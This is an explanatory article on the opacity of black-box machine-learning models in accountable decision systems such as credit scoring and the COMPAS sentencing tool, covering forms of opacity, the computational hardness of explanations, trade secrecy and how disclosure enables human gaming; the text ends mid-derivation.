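# Opacity of black-box machine-learning models and the options for reducing it in governed systems

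## What a black-box model is and who cannot see into it

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer program has derived from past examples. It turns inputs, such as a person's records, into an output, such as a risk score. A model is called a black box, or opaque, when a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output, because its owner keeps it secret, because it is too complex, or both. Banks, welfare offices, employers and courts use such models when they decide who gets a loan, a benefit, a job or bail. The three main proposed remedies are to publish the source code (the program text that humans wrote), disclose which variables influenced a decision, or build a readable model from the start.

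Opacity matters most in a governed system, meaning a decision system whose operator must answer for it to a law, a regulator, a court or binding internal rules. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: outsiders can observe the operator's conduct (information), a competent body can make the operator justify it (debate), and that body can impose consequences (judgment). Opacity removes the information, which leaves little basis for debate or judgment. One of Rost's cases is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS although the court could not check the vendor's secret method. Instead, it required written warnings and barred judges from letting the score determine a sentence.

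### The parts of a decision system

Suppose a bank has records of 200,000 old loans to households, each with forty facts about the borrower (income, debts, missed payments and so on) and a note of whether the borrower defaulted within two years. The bank's programmers write a program that searches these records for a formula that would have predicted the defaults well. When a new applicant asks for a loan, the bank puts her forty facts into the formula and gets an estimated probability of default, say 11%. The bank's cut-off is 9%, so her file goes to a loan officer, who may approve the loan anyway but usually refuses.

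"The algorithm" could mean any of five things here. The training data are the 200,000 records, including the bank's choice of what to count as a default. The training code is the program that fits the formula to those records. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers the fitting produces, and they determine every later score. The decision threshold of 9% is a business choice, and the bank could refuse many more people by lowering it to 6% without changing the model. The human procedure around the score determines who sees it, whether the officer may override it, and where the applicant can complain.

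Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, divide the system into more parts, including the easily overlooked relation between what the system predicts and what the decision-maker should ideally judge. For example, default within two years is a proxy for being a bad risk, but a borrower who fell ill, defaulted and later repaid everything is still recorded as a failure. Nobody could tell from the code whether the proxy is fair.

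The three remedies reveal different parts of this system. Releasing the source code reveals the training code and the program that applies the formula, plus the threshold if a programmer wrote it there. The parameters and the data are in separate files, so a reader who has only the code learns how the bank made its formula but not what the formula is. Disclosing the influential variables gives the applicant a statement computed from the trained model, such as "missed payments counted most against you", without showing any part of the system directly. An interpretable model is a learned model simple or constrained enough for a person to trace how it reaches its output. It makes the parameters readable, provided the bank shows them to somebody. None of the three remedies reveals the human procedure, and a reader still needs facts about the training data to judge whether the past borrowers resemble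 the current applicants.

### Three forms of opacity

Much of the later literature starts from a distinction in Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about spam filters, credit scoring and other systems that classify and rank. Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or a state, technical illiteracy (reading code is a specialised skill), and a mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning. The mismatch arises because training is high-dimensional optimisation. The program adjusts many numbers together until they fit data with many variables, and the result may not break down into steps or reasons that a person can understand.

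Each form of opacity needs a different remedy. If the bank is hiding a short formula, a regulator can order it to disclose the formula, which largely solves the problem. Rost puts COMPAS in this category, arguing that any reviewer with statistical training could assess the tool's reasoning if the vendor gave access. If the bank instead publishes everything as several thousand lines of code, an applicant who cannot read code needs to learn programming or, more realistically, have someone competent read it for her. If the formula contains ten million parameters, publishing them ends the secrecy, but hardly anyone understands the model better, and expertise helps little. The bank then has to use a simpler model or attach a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output that a separate method produces after training.

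The forms of opacity are less distinct than the list suggests. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) stresses that opacity depends on the user as well as the system, and finds "illiteracy" too narrow a word for the user's side of it. Some people are competent enough in principle to interrogate a large model but still cannot, because it has too many connections and weights. The forms can also occur together. A vendor may keep secret a model that its own engineers could not explain, in which case a disclosure order would end the secrecy but leave the model unexplained.

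*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) divides opacity differently from Burrell. "Shallow" opacity comes from power structures, "standard" opacity comes from the method of processing, and "deep" opacity concerns the information in the data and what new methods or additional data might do with it. Burrell's scheme has no counterpart to deep opacity. When an applicant hands over two years of bank statements, neither the applicant nor the bank can know what a later technique will be able to infer from them. The paper concludes that avoiding standard and deep opacity would take massive changes in data science, in particular giving up identifiable data, so the three remedies for unreadable models can do little about deep opacity.

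### Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Creel sets aside secrecy and illiteracy and examines what skilled people with full access can still fail to see. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rule the system follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that rule. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, on particular hardware and data.

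An analyst at the bank might know the formula perfectly but not know that the program treats a blank income field as an income of zero, which is a structural gap. Or she might know both the formula and the code but not know that the credit bureau sent another person's file on the day in question. The applicant's complaint may well be about this second kind of problem, which only a record of the run would reveal.

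Creel's cases come mostly from science. Researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, computed the same model with two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. Cosmic rays can flip bits in balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data, which is hard to detect from the algorithm or the code alone. One case comes from the courts. Risk scores for defendants often use the number of prior arrests, so where police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same conduct, the scores are skewed too. To detect this, one has to know how the data were collected, because the skew is not visible in the algorithm or the code.

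Any of the three kinds of knowledge can exist without the others. Creel disagrees on this point with the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who expected that breaking a computation into steps and checking each one would lead to an understanding of the whole. Neural networks, which are models built from layers of many simple units, are a problem for that view. Someone with the input and the weights could trace how every unit responds to an image and still not know why the network classified it correctly or how much each unit contributed.

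Creel notes that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that results from it. The bank's programmers will usually know the first exactly, since it is often in a textbook. The lender can then truthfully say that it knows how its algorithm works, but that doesn't help the applicants it has refused. Even someone who knows the learning algorithm may be unable to follow how a particular training run arrived at its result. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this "learning opacity" and distinguishes it from "prediction opacity", which is the opacity of the resulting algorithm.

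### Five classes of system

Some automated decisions involve no black box, and some involve no machine learning at all. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes. It separates systems only where the technical difference changes what people can do, for example whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect its logic.

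| Class | What sets it apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People wrote the decision rules | Benefit-eligibility software in Florida, Texas and California |
| Glass-box | The rules come from data, and experts can still inspect them | The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which scores families from 1 to 20 for risk of child abuse or neglect |
| Black-box | The rules come from data, and even experts cannot meaningfully inspect them | Amazon's abandoned résumé screener |
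| General-purpose | A provider trains a model on broad tasks, and other organisations adapt it | New York City's MyCity chatbot for business owners |
| Agentic | The system pursues goals over many steps and acts on its surroundings | Estonia's Bürokratt, a government chatbot now under conversion |

"Glass-box system" is another name for an interpretable model. The Allegheny tool, for example, uses logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. An auditor can therefore see which variables raise a family's score. General-purpose systems, including the large language models behind chatbots, are a subset of black-box systems, and agentic systems are a subset of general-purpose systems.

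The labels are misleading in two ways. First, they classify systems by how they work, regardless of who may inspect them. A secret logistic regression would count as glass-box in this typology, though a defendant or loan applicant would find it as opaque as any neural network. Second, legibility is a matter of degree in every class. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that a person may be unable to hold in mind thousands of intersecting hand-written rules or a regression with thousands of variables. Real systems also mix the classes. The bank's score, for example, is learned, while its 9% cut-off is a hand-coded rule.

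The same team reviewed 91 highly cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025 and found that 50 of them, or 55%, gave too little technical detail to tell what kind of system they had studied. Among the rest, 19 studied black-box systems, 11 general-purpose, four glass-box, two hand-coded and none agentic. In 31% of the papers, the system that motivated the work differed in an important way from the one studied, as when a paper opens with the dangers of opaque risk scores and then examines a rule-based calculator. And 41% drew conclusions broader than their evidence supported. These figures are probably low, because second coders could remove a colleague's finding of imprecision but could not add one. The lack of papers on agentic systems may be partly because the sample favours older papers, which have had more time to collect citations. Even so, when someone claims that "AI in government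 is opaque", it is worth asking which class of system they mean.

### Who needs to know what

The applicant whom the bank turned down wants to know whether it had her facts right, what counted against her, and whether she can object or change something. She probably has no use for the code. The loan officer must decide whether to believe the 11% on his screen in this case, so he needs to know what the number estimates, which kinds of people the bank tested the model on, and where it tends to go wrong. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a recruitment tool whose maker might disclose that its predictions work well for candidates with traditional educational backgrounds but may work less well for people with non-traditional careers.

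An auditor, who examines the system against a stated standard and did not build it, needs the code, the data and enough detail to reproduce the results. A general description is not enough, because a company can say that its hiring model respects "fairness" even when the training data favour one group. A court settling a single dispute needs to know what the system did in that case and whether the method is sound enough to rely on. A judge can examine the relevant material without making it public.

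For the public, on whose behalf Cofone and Strandburg think decision-makers act, the most useful information is what they call an error profile, which shows how often the system errs in each direction, overall and for particular groups. At the bank, this would be the share of reliable borrowers it refuses and the share of defaulters it accepts. A lender has trouble producing the first figure because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg answer that an operator with no error profile for an important system has already failed a minimum standard, and that anyone can count outcomes by group without knowing which decisions were right. Such counts are better at revealing disparities between groups than at measuring errors.

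Competitors would like the model's variables, design and weights so that they can copy or improve it, which is one reason firms resist disclosure. Anything the bank publishes is available to competitors and loan applicants as well as the rest of the public. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want lawmakers to decide separately, for each kind of information, who may receive it.

These audiences face different obstacles. The applicant may well face secrecy, technical illiteracy and complexity together. The officer may be little better off if his bank bought the score from a vendor that will not explain it. The vendor's engineers face only complexity, but they may know little about lending, and judging a learned credit model takes knowledge of both lending and data science.

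## Why a complex model is hard to read even with full access

Even if the bank publishes everything, including the training code, the parameters, the 200,000 loan records and the 9% cut-off, a team of statisticians with unlimited time may still be unable to work out why it refused an applicant. A model can contain far more than a person can keep in mind, and its parts may not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason.

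### Counting what there is to read

A smaller version of the bank's model might use twenty yes/no facts about each borrower, such as whether she owns her home or has missed a payment. These facts can combine in 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways, so a complete list of the model's outputs would have that many rows. Reading one row a second without a break would take about twelve days. With forty facts, it would take almost 35,000 years.

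A reader doesn't need the full list if a short formula generates it. In a linear score, each "yes" adds a fixed number of points to a starting value, so the formula needs only 21 numbers, which are the twenty weights and the starting value. Anyone can use them to work out any of the million rows by hand. Other kinds of model need more numbers.

| Model over twenty yes/no variables | What a reader faces |
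|---|---|
| Linear score | 21 numbers |
| Linear score plus a weight for each of the 190 pairs | 211 numbers |
| The same plus a weight for each of the 1,140 triples | 1,351 numbers |
| Neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units | 12,301 numbers |
| 500 decision trees of depth 6 | up to 32,000 leaves (end points, each with its own output) |
| A separate output for every combination | 1,048,576 numbers |

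A complex model is hard to read partly because of its size, but also because a single parameter usually means very little without the others. A linear score with 5,000 weights is tedious to read, but a reader can still look up one weight and learn what it does.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Interactions between variables are the most common reason a complex model is hard to read. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Suppose the bank's model gives a risk of 8% to borrowers who have neither moved house nor changed jobs in the past year. Moving alone raises the risk to 12%, and so does changing jobs alone, but borrowers who did both, perhaps because they moved for better work, are back at 8%. With a cut-off of 9%, a recent move puts an applicant who kept the same job over the cut-off and brings one who changed jobs back under it. If the four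 groups are equally large, the average effect of moving is zero, and an analyst who looked only at averages would conclude that it didn't matter. An analyst could check all 190 pairs of the model's twenty variables for interactions in a day or two. But a tree of depth 6 can make its output depend on six variables at once, and there are 38,760 ways to choose six variables from twenty.

A model's response to quantities such as income can also be non-linear. A linear score subtracts the same number of points for every extra thousand of income. In real records, risk might fall steeply up to a modest income, level off, then rise again among people with high but irregular earnings. The reader then needs a curve instead of one number. This is manageable when each variable has a single curve, but the model becomes much harder to read when the income curve differs between tenants and owners, and differs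 again with age.

Correlated inputs make even the 21-number score hard to read. Suppose nearly everybody with an overdraft also has a credit-card balance. A score that adds one point for each gives these people the same total as a score that adds six points for the overdraft and subtracts four for the card balance, so there is little in the data to distinguish the two. Someone reading the second score would think that card debt makes a borrower safer, when the fitting program just happened to split the points that way. The reader can't tell this from the weights alone and has to go back to the training data. The split matters for the few applicants who have a card balance but no overdraft.

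Combining many decision trees creates a different problem, because no single path explains the result. In a single tree, an applicant's answers to a sequence of questions lead along one path to one leaf. A random forest combines many trees trained on varied samples of the data. With 500 trees, the applicant's data follows 500 paths with up to 3,000 tests in total, and the forest then averages the results or takes a majority vote. An analyst can inspect every test, but if 312 trees predict refusal and 188 predict approval, the refusal results from 312 paths that may be quite different from one another.

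The intermediate steps in a neural network have no names. Each unit in a hidden layer adds up its inputs with learned weights and typically passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the next layer does the same with those results. Programmers choose how many units there are, but training determines what each one responds to. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, imagine an image-recognition network in which one such quantity is the seventh power of one pixel's value, divided by the cube of a second, times a third, times the cube root of a fourth. Real networks rarely compute anything so elaborate, but the example shows that a formula can be exact and complete even when there is no word for what it measures. Researchers can look for a meaning afterwards, and they sometimes find that a unit responds to an edge or a colour pattern. They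 do the same with language models, at a far larger scale.

### Digits and spam

Burrell's article on opacity gives the example of a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Its inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and a hidden layer sits between them and the ten possible answers. A person would explain that a scrawl is an 8 because it has two loops, one on top of the other, or a 7 because it has a bar and a slanting line. Burrell shows each hidden unit as a small picture of the pixels it responds to, and the pictures are mostly blotches. The network has not divided the task into bars, loops and diagonals, because training adjusted the weights only to get the digits right and did not require parts that a person would pick out.

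The other example, a spam filter, is more surprising because the model is so simple. It ignores word order, gives each word in a vocabulary a weight, and adds up the weights of the words in a message. People tend to recognise spam by genre, such as fake bank notices or strangers' requests for help moving a fortune out of Nigeria. The filter has no such categories, and some of its heaviest weights fall on mundane words like "our" and "click". Anyone can list the words that led the filter to flag a message, and that list describes the calculation accurately and completely. But it doesn't explain well why the message is spam, and it gives little idea of whether the filter would catch the same fraud in different words.

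The bank has less of this problem because "missed payments" already means something to a borrower. The digit and spam-filter examples are more like systems that use raw data, such as scanned documents, free text or long lists of transactions.

### Asking a model about one decision

The applicant might be satisfied with the answer to a narrow question about her own case, without understanding the whole model. A computer with full access could search for that answer. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard that search is for different kinds of model, assuming yes/no inputs and a yes/no decision.

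For example, a bank might use a small points system that refuses anyone with 8 points or more. One applicant has 12 points, with 5 for missed payments, 4 for high debt, 2 for a new job and 1 for a recent move.

One change is enough to flip the decision. Without the missed payments, the applicant would have 7 points and get the loan.

Missed payments and high debt add up to 9 points, so the bank would refuse her whatever the other two answers were. Computer scientists call a set of facts that guarantees the decision a sufficient reason, and they usually look for the smallest one.

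The other three answers can combine in eight ways. With missed payments on her file, five of those eight combinations lead to refusal.

All this is trivial with four variables, but the results concern how the work grows as models get larger. Computer scientists regard a problem as tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time way to find one. A polynomial-time method for any one of these problems would give one for all of them and prove that P = NP, which most researchers think is false. For coNP-complete problems, the "no" answers are quick to check instead. Problems complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ are believed to be harder still, and would probably stay hard even for a machine that could instantly answer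 every NP question. The #P-complete problems are counting problems, which researchers widely believe are harder than all of these.

Barceló and colleagues compared linear models, neural networks and a family of decision diagrams that includes decision trees. A decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that its branches can rejoin. In the diagrams they studied, no path tests the same variable twice.

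| Question | Linear model | Decision diagram | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a flip with at most k changes? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k facts? | Polynomial | NP-complete, even for trees | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this given set of facts sufficient? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How many completions of a partial file get a "yes"? | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |

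Linear models are easy to analyze because the main step is sorting. To find the fewest changes that would reverse a decision, the computer ranks the applicant's facts by how many points each contributes to the decision and changes them from the top until the outcome switches. The same ranking gives the smallest sufficient reason, which is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision. For a tree, the computer can find the fewest changes by going to each leaf with the opposite decision, counting how many of the applicant's answers would have to be different for her to reach it, and taking the lowest count.

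Neural networks allow no such shortcut, at least in the worst case. A network can imitate any logical circuit, so it can encode a hard puzzle. The proof for the flip question uses the puzzle of choosing the fewest points in a graph so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end. A fast general method for finding the smallest flip would also solve that puzzle quickly.

The results partly support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. They don't settle which of the two is easier, because linear models do better on smallest reasons and trees do better on counting. Counting is hard for linear models in general, but it becomes feasible when the weights are small whole numbers, and good approximations are available even without that restriction. Depth also seems to matter. Under a further unproved assumption, and for networks whose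 weights have few digits, Barceló and colleagues show that the flip question is harder for 36-layer networks than for six-layer ones.

### Why even a tree can be hard to question

A decision tree is the textbook example of a readable model, yet it has an NP-complete entry in the table. The path an applicant follows is always a sufficient reason, since anyone who gives the same answers reaches the same leaf. But the path may contain tests that made no difference. For instance, the tree may test home ownership near the top but lead to refusal for people like her whether or not they own a home.

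To find the smallest reason, the computer has to look at the leaves she didn't reach. A set of facts is sufficient if, for every leaf that ends in approval, at least one of the facts contradicts the path to it. The task is to find the smallest such set. This resembles placing the fewest fire stations so that every district has one nearby, and problems of that sort are often NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues proved that the structure of a tree doesn't make the task easier in general.

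*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites earlier results showing that a computer can find a reason for a tree in polynomial time if the reason only has to be free of surplus. One way is to start with all the applicant's facts and drop them one at a time, keeping only those that are needed. The result can be longer than necessary. In the points example, missed payments, the new job and the move add up to exactly 8, so none of the three can be dropped, yet missed payments and debt are enough on their own. Finding a reason without surplus becomes NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem), even for a single tree, if the facts only have to make refusal very likely.

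Other readable models have the same weakness. The overview in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) includes a result that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard for a decision list, which is an ordered series of if-then rules. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) examines how hard such problems are for trees, rule lists and forests, which it covers because their inner workings are fully accessible.

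### Combining simple models

The predictions of a forest of decision trees are harder to explain than those of a single tree, and Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, trace the difficulty to the way the trees are combined. Finding the fewest feature changes that would flip a prediction takes polynomial time for one tree but is NP-complete for a forest. Finding the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the prediction is NP-complete for one tree and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for a forest. Using smaller trees does not help in general, because the problems stay hard even when every tree has a small fixed size.

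Sorting is enough to find the smallest input change that flips the prediction of a single linear model, but for two linear models combined, the problem is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues prove this by starting from a classic NP-complete problem, which is to pick numbers from a list that add up exactly to a target. Two linear models can express that problem because their two cut-offs together can require a total to equal the target.

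Tree ensembles are easier to analyze if they contain few trees. A computer can consider every way of taking one leaf from each tree and check which combinations a single applicant could reach. Three trees with 64 leaves each give 262,144 combinations, which a laptop can easily check. With 500 such trees, the number of combinations has 904 digits. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise practitioners who want to compute explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. This makes the computation easier, but a person may find a very deep tree harder to follow.

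Artelt and colleagues show that even finding a change close to the smallest can be hard. They use a common formulation in which the program minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for missing the desired output. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a total within even an exponentially large multiple of the lowest possible. They prove this for neural networks with one hidden layer, averages of decision trees, and nearest-neighbour models, which base each output on the most similar past cases. All three proofs assume yes/no inputs, and much less is known about continuous inputs such as income.

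These worst-case results mean that no efficient method works for every model of a given kind, but the bank has one particular model, which may be far from the worst case. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) converts forests trained on a wide range of datasets into logical circuits, from which a program can list every sufficient reason and every shortest way to flip a decision. The conversion takes a lot of computation, but it works. Artelt and colleagues note that rough search methods often produce useful answers, though without any guarantee. They suggest aiming for a reasonable counterfactual explanation (a statement of which change in the inputs would have changed the decision) rather than the best one. If a law or a contract requires the exact smallest change, however, they conclude that some kinds of model may be unsuitable.

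The results establish that even a computer with full access to a model can face a hard problem. They do not measure how well a person understands the model, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that they do. A linear score with 50,000 weights counts as easy by the flip test, although no applicant could understand it. A tree with twelve leaves is easy for everyone to understand, regardless of the theoretical results for trees in general.

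### Are human decision-makers any clearer?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold algorithms to a double standard, since a loan officer's brain is also a black box but nobody asks to inspect it. People can give reasons for their decisions, but those reasons may be rationalisations made up afterwards. They quote one researcher's remark that a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven one. They also cite a review which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways, and note that appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

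Zerilli and colleagues still want algorithms to be explained, but in the way people explain decisions to each other, by giving a few deciding factors and leaving out the underlying mechanism. In their car insurance examples, a driver gets a list of the factors that counted for and against her, or is told that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had driven less at night. They think the standard should depend on the stakes and apply equally to people and machines. They allow that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

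Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that reasons of this kind are sometimes useless. After Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people, one could say that the control system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. But investigators needed to know that the system relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed. Design-level explanations like this are often available for software but seldom for brains. Designers can also change software, which makes them more responsible for its mistakes than for another person's. The plane's control system was hand-coded, so the case is more about engineering faults than learned weights, but the point also applies to a credit model that goes wrong because of a blank field in a file.

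Their other argument applies directly to learned models. If the quantity that decides a network's output has no human meaning, then any explanation of the network's "reasons" in ordinary words is at best an approximation, and nobody can confirm that it matches what the network computed. This argument seems right for image recognition but weaker for the bank, whose inputs at least have ordinary names.

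Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if people and machines are equally opaque, they are opaque in different ways. In Hill's view, human thinking evolved slowly and works much the same in everyone, so its failures are familiar, while AI systems change quickly and are trained on many different datasets for many different goals. For example, a loan officer would ask about a blank income field that a program reads as zero. Hill offers no measurements, and the evidence about judges suggests that human decision-makers are less uniform than the argument requires. But unfamiliar errors are a good reason to examine a machine more closely, even if the human it replaces was no easier to understand.

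The formal results also complicate the objection. The statement about driving less at night is a flip, and finding the smallest flip for a neural network is NP-complete. So the best version of the modest, human sort of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues recommend can be hard to compute. Some flip can often be found, though, and the bank, or an auditor with access, can easily verify it by changing the entry in the file and running the model again. A claim that certain facts were enough to refuse her, whatever else was in her file, is much harder to verify on a neural network, because that problem is coNP-complete. Neither check is possible with a human decision-maker, because a loan officer can't assess the same applicant again with one fact changed and no memory of the first meeting.

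## Keeping a model secret: trade secrets and gaming

Even a skilled team with full access may fail to understand a complex model, but most outsiders can't try because the owner refuses to show it to them. Owners usually say that competitors would copy the model or that the people it scores would learn to cheat. Both can happen, but how much secrecy these risks justify depends on what the model uses, who paid for it and who is asking to see it.

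### What trade-secret law protects

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep from them. Both a recipe and the weights of a credit model can be trade secrets. The law forbids people to steal the secret or to pass it on in breach of a promise, but it allows them to work out the same formula on their own or by taking apart a product they have bought.

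Cofone and Strandburg argue that reverse engineering and independent discovery hardly limit trade secrecy for decision models. A manufacturer can buy a rival's engine and take it apart, but a bank's competitors can't buy its loan refusals, which are scattered among thousands of applicants. They also lack the 200,000 loan records used to build the bank's formula. The bank could therefore keep its model secret for decades, even if the model was cheap to build because the bank had collected the records anyway.

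The usual justification for trade secrecy is that firms would invest less in new models if rivals could copy them immediately. This argument doesn't apply to an agency that builds its own model with public money, and it is weak when an agency pays a vendor for a custom design, since the price already covers the development. Cofone and Strandburg find the argument more plausible for ready-made products sold to many customers. Even then, the market rewards good models only if buyers can recognise them. Agencies buy on the public's behalf, and the public can't judge a model it knows nothing about.

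### Loomis, Rodriguez and COMPAS

COMPAS is a ready-made product of this kind, which several American states have used. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment, which scored his risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending on scales from one to ten. Loomis scored as high risk on all three. The judge mentioned this when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

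Loomis argued that he had a constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check whether his COMPAS scores were accurate. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), he had the scores and a list of 21 questions with his answers, including that he had 12 previous arrests. He did not have the weights or the method for turning answers into scores, which the vendor, Northpointe, treated as a trade secret. The two sides disagreed even about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared men with other men.

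All seven justices ruled against Loomis, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The court reasoned that he could check the answers for mistakes and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. It also noted the trial judge's later statement that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS.

The court did restrict future use. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. A judge who considers them must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry a written warning with these points:

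- The vendor has invoked secrecy to withhold the weights and the scoring method.
- The scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Its makers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not develop it for sentencing.

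These warnings give a judge reasons for caution but no way to decide how much to discount a score of 8. Chief Justice Roggensack added in a separate opinion that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. That distinction is hard to enforce because nobody can measure how much a score influenced a judge. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers, yet had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief about it. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

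The Wisconsin Supreme Court never examined whether the COMPAS formula deserved protection. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) performed as well as COMPAS, and other researchers later got similar accuracy from a short list of rules. If that is right, a competitor would have gained little from seeing the formula.

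The case of Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York, shows why letting people check their answers may not be enough. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported in 2017 that a parole board had turned him down in 2016 because of a high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. Rodriguez found what he said was a wrong answer on his form, but without the weights he couldn't show how much it had affected the score, and he couldn't persuade anyone to correct it. Someone with access to the program could have measured the effect by changing the disputed answer and running the program again, which would have revealed almost nothing about the formula. Rodriguez won parole in 2017.

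### When disclosure lets people cheat

Gaming means changing one's data or behaviour to get a favourable decision one doesn't deserve. Preventing it would be a poor reason for keeping COMPAS secret, since the scores depend largely on criminal history, which a defendant can't change. The bank has more reason to worry about gaming. If it announced that a large card balance on the day of application counts against applicants, an applicant could borrow from her sister to clear the card that morning, then run the balance up again a week later.

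This trick meets all four conditions that Cofone and Strandburg set for a serious risk of gaming. The score is an imperfect measure of risk. The disclosure concerns something she can change, and changing it costs her less than the loan is worth to her. The change also makes her look like a safer borrower without lowering her actual risk. They argue that disclosure adds little danger if any of these conditions is missing.

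| What the bank discloses | What an applicant can do about it | What happens to her real risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age counts | Nothing | No change |
| Missed payments in the past two years count | Pay on time from now on, which is slow and costly | It probably falls |
| Card balance on the day counts | Move the debt elsewhere for a week | No change |
| Stated income counts, and the bank doesn't check it | Lie | No change |
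| The file includes a debt that belongs to someone else | Have it removed | No change, but the score is now more accurate |
| The bank trained the model on loans to households | Nothing | No change |

Applicants can game only the card balance and the unchecked income. The bank benefits when an applicant starts paying on time, because she becomes a better borrower, and when she gets a stranger's debt removed from her file, because that corrects the bank's mistake.

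The income row shows that the danger often comes from not checking people's answers. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a census in Indonesia that added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people underreported owning one by 16%, apparently to look poorer. A bank that asks for payslips takes much less risk by disclosing that income counts.

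### An experiment in Nairobi

The same three economists measured how much accuracy an organisation loses when it reveals its rule. They worked with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of how they used their phones, such as how many calls they made and texts they sent. Lenders in Kenya use similar data to score borrowers, and about 27% of Kenyan adults had a loan from such a lender at the time.

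Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they offered weekly cash rewards. In one challenge, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if a formula based on their phone use classed them as high earners. Other challenges rewarded people for looking intelligent or technically skilled. Each formula was linear and used at most three features. Every participant saw the goal and the reward, and the researchers randomly chose who would also see the formula and a calculator for trying out different numbers of calls and texts. Focus groups had struggled with decimals, according to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), so the app gave the formula in plain language, such as five shillings for every ten calls.

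The researchers then compared what the formula paid each person with what she should have received given her actual income, intelligence and so on. The 2025 version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight), reports a typical error of $3.78 with a standard formula that participants could not see. When participants could see it, the error was $4.64, or 23% higher. The standard error of that increase is 5.9 percentage points, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

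They also tested a formula that they had designed to withstand disclosure. In earlier weeks they had paid participants to change one habit at a time, for example with three shillings for every text, to learn how easily people could change each habit. Their model assumes that the cost of changing a habit rises with the square of the change. If the formula pays *w* cents for each extra action and the cost of a change of size *d* is ½*cd*², a person gains most by choosing

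*d* = *w*/*c*.
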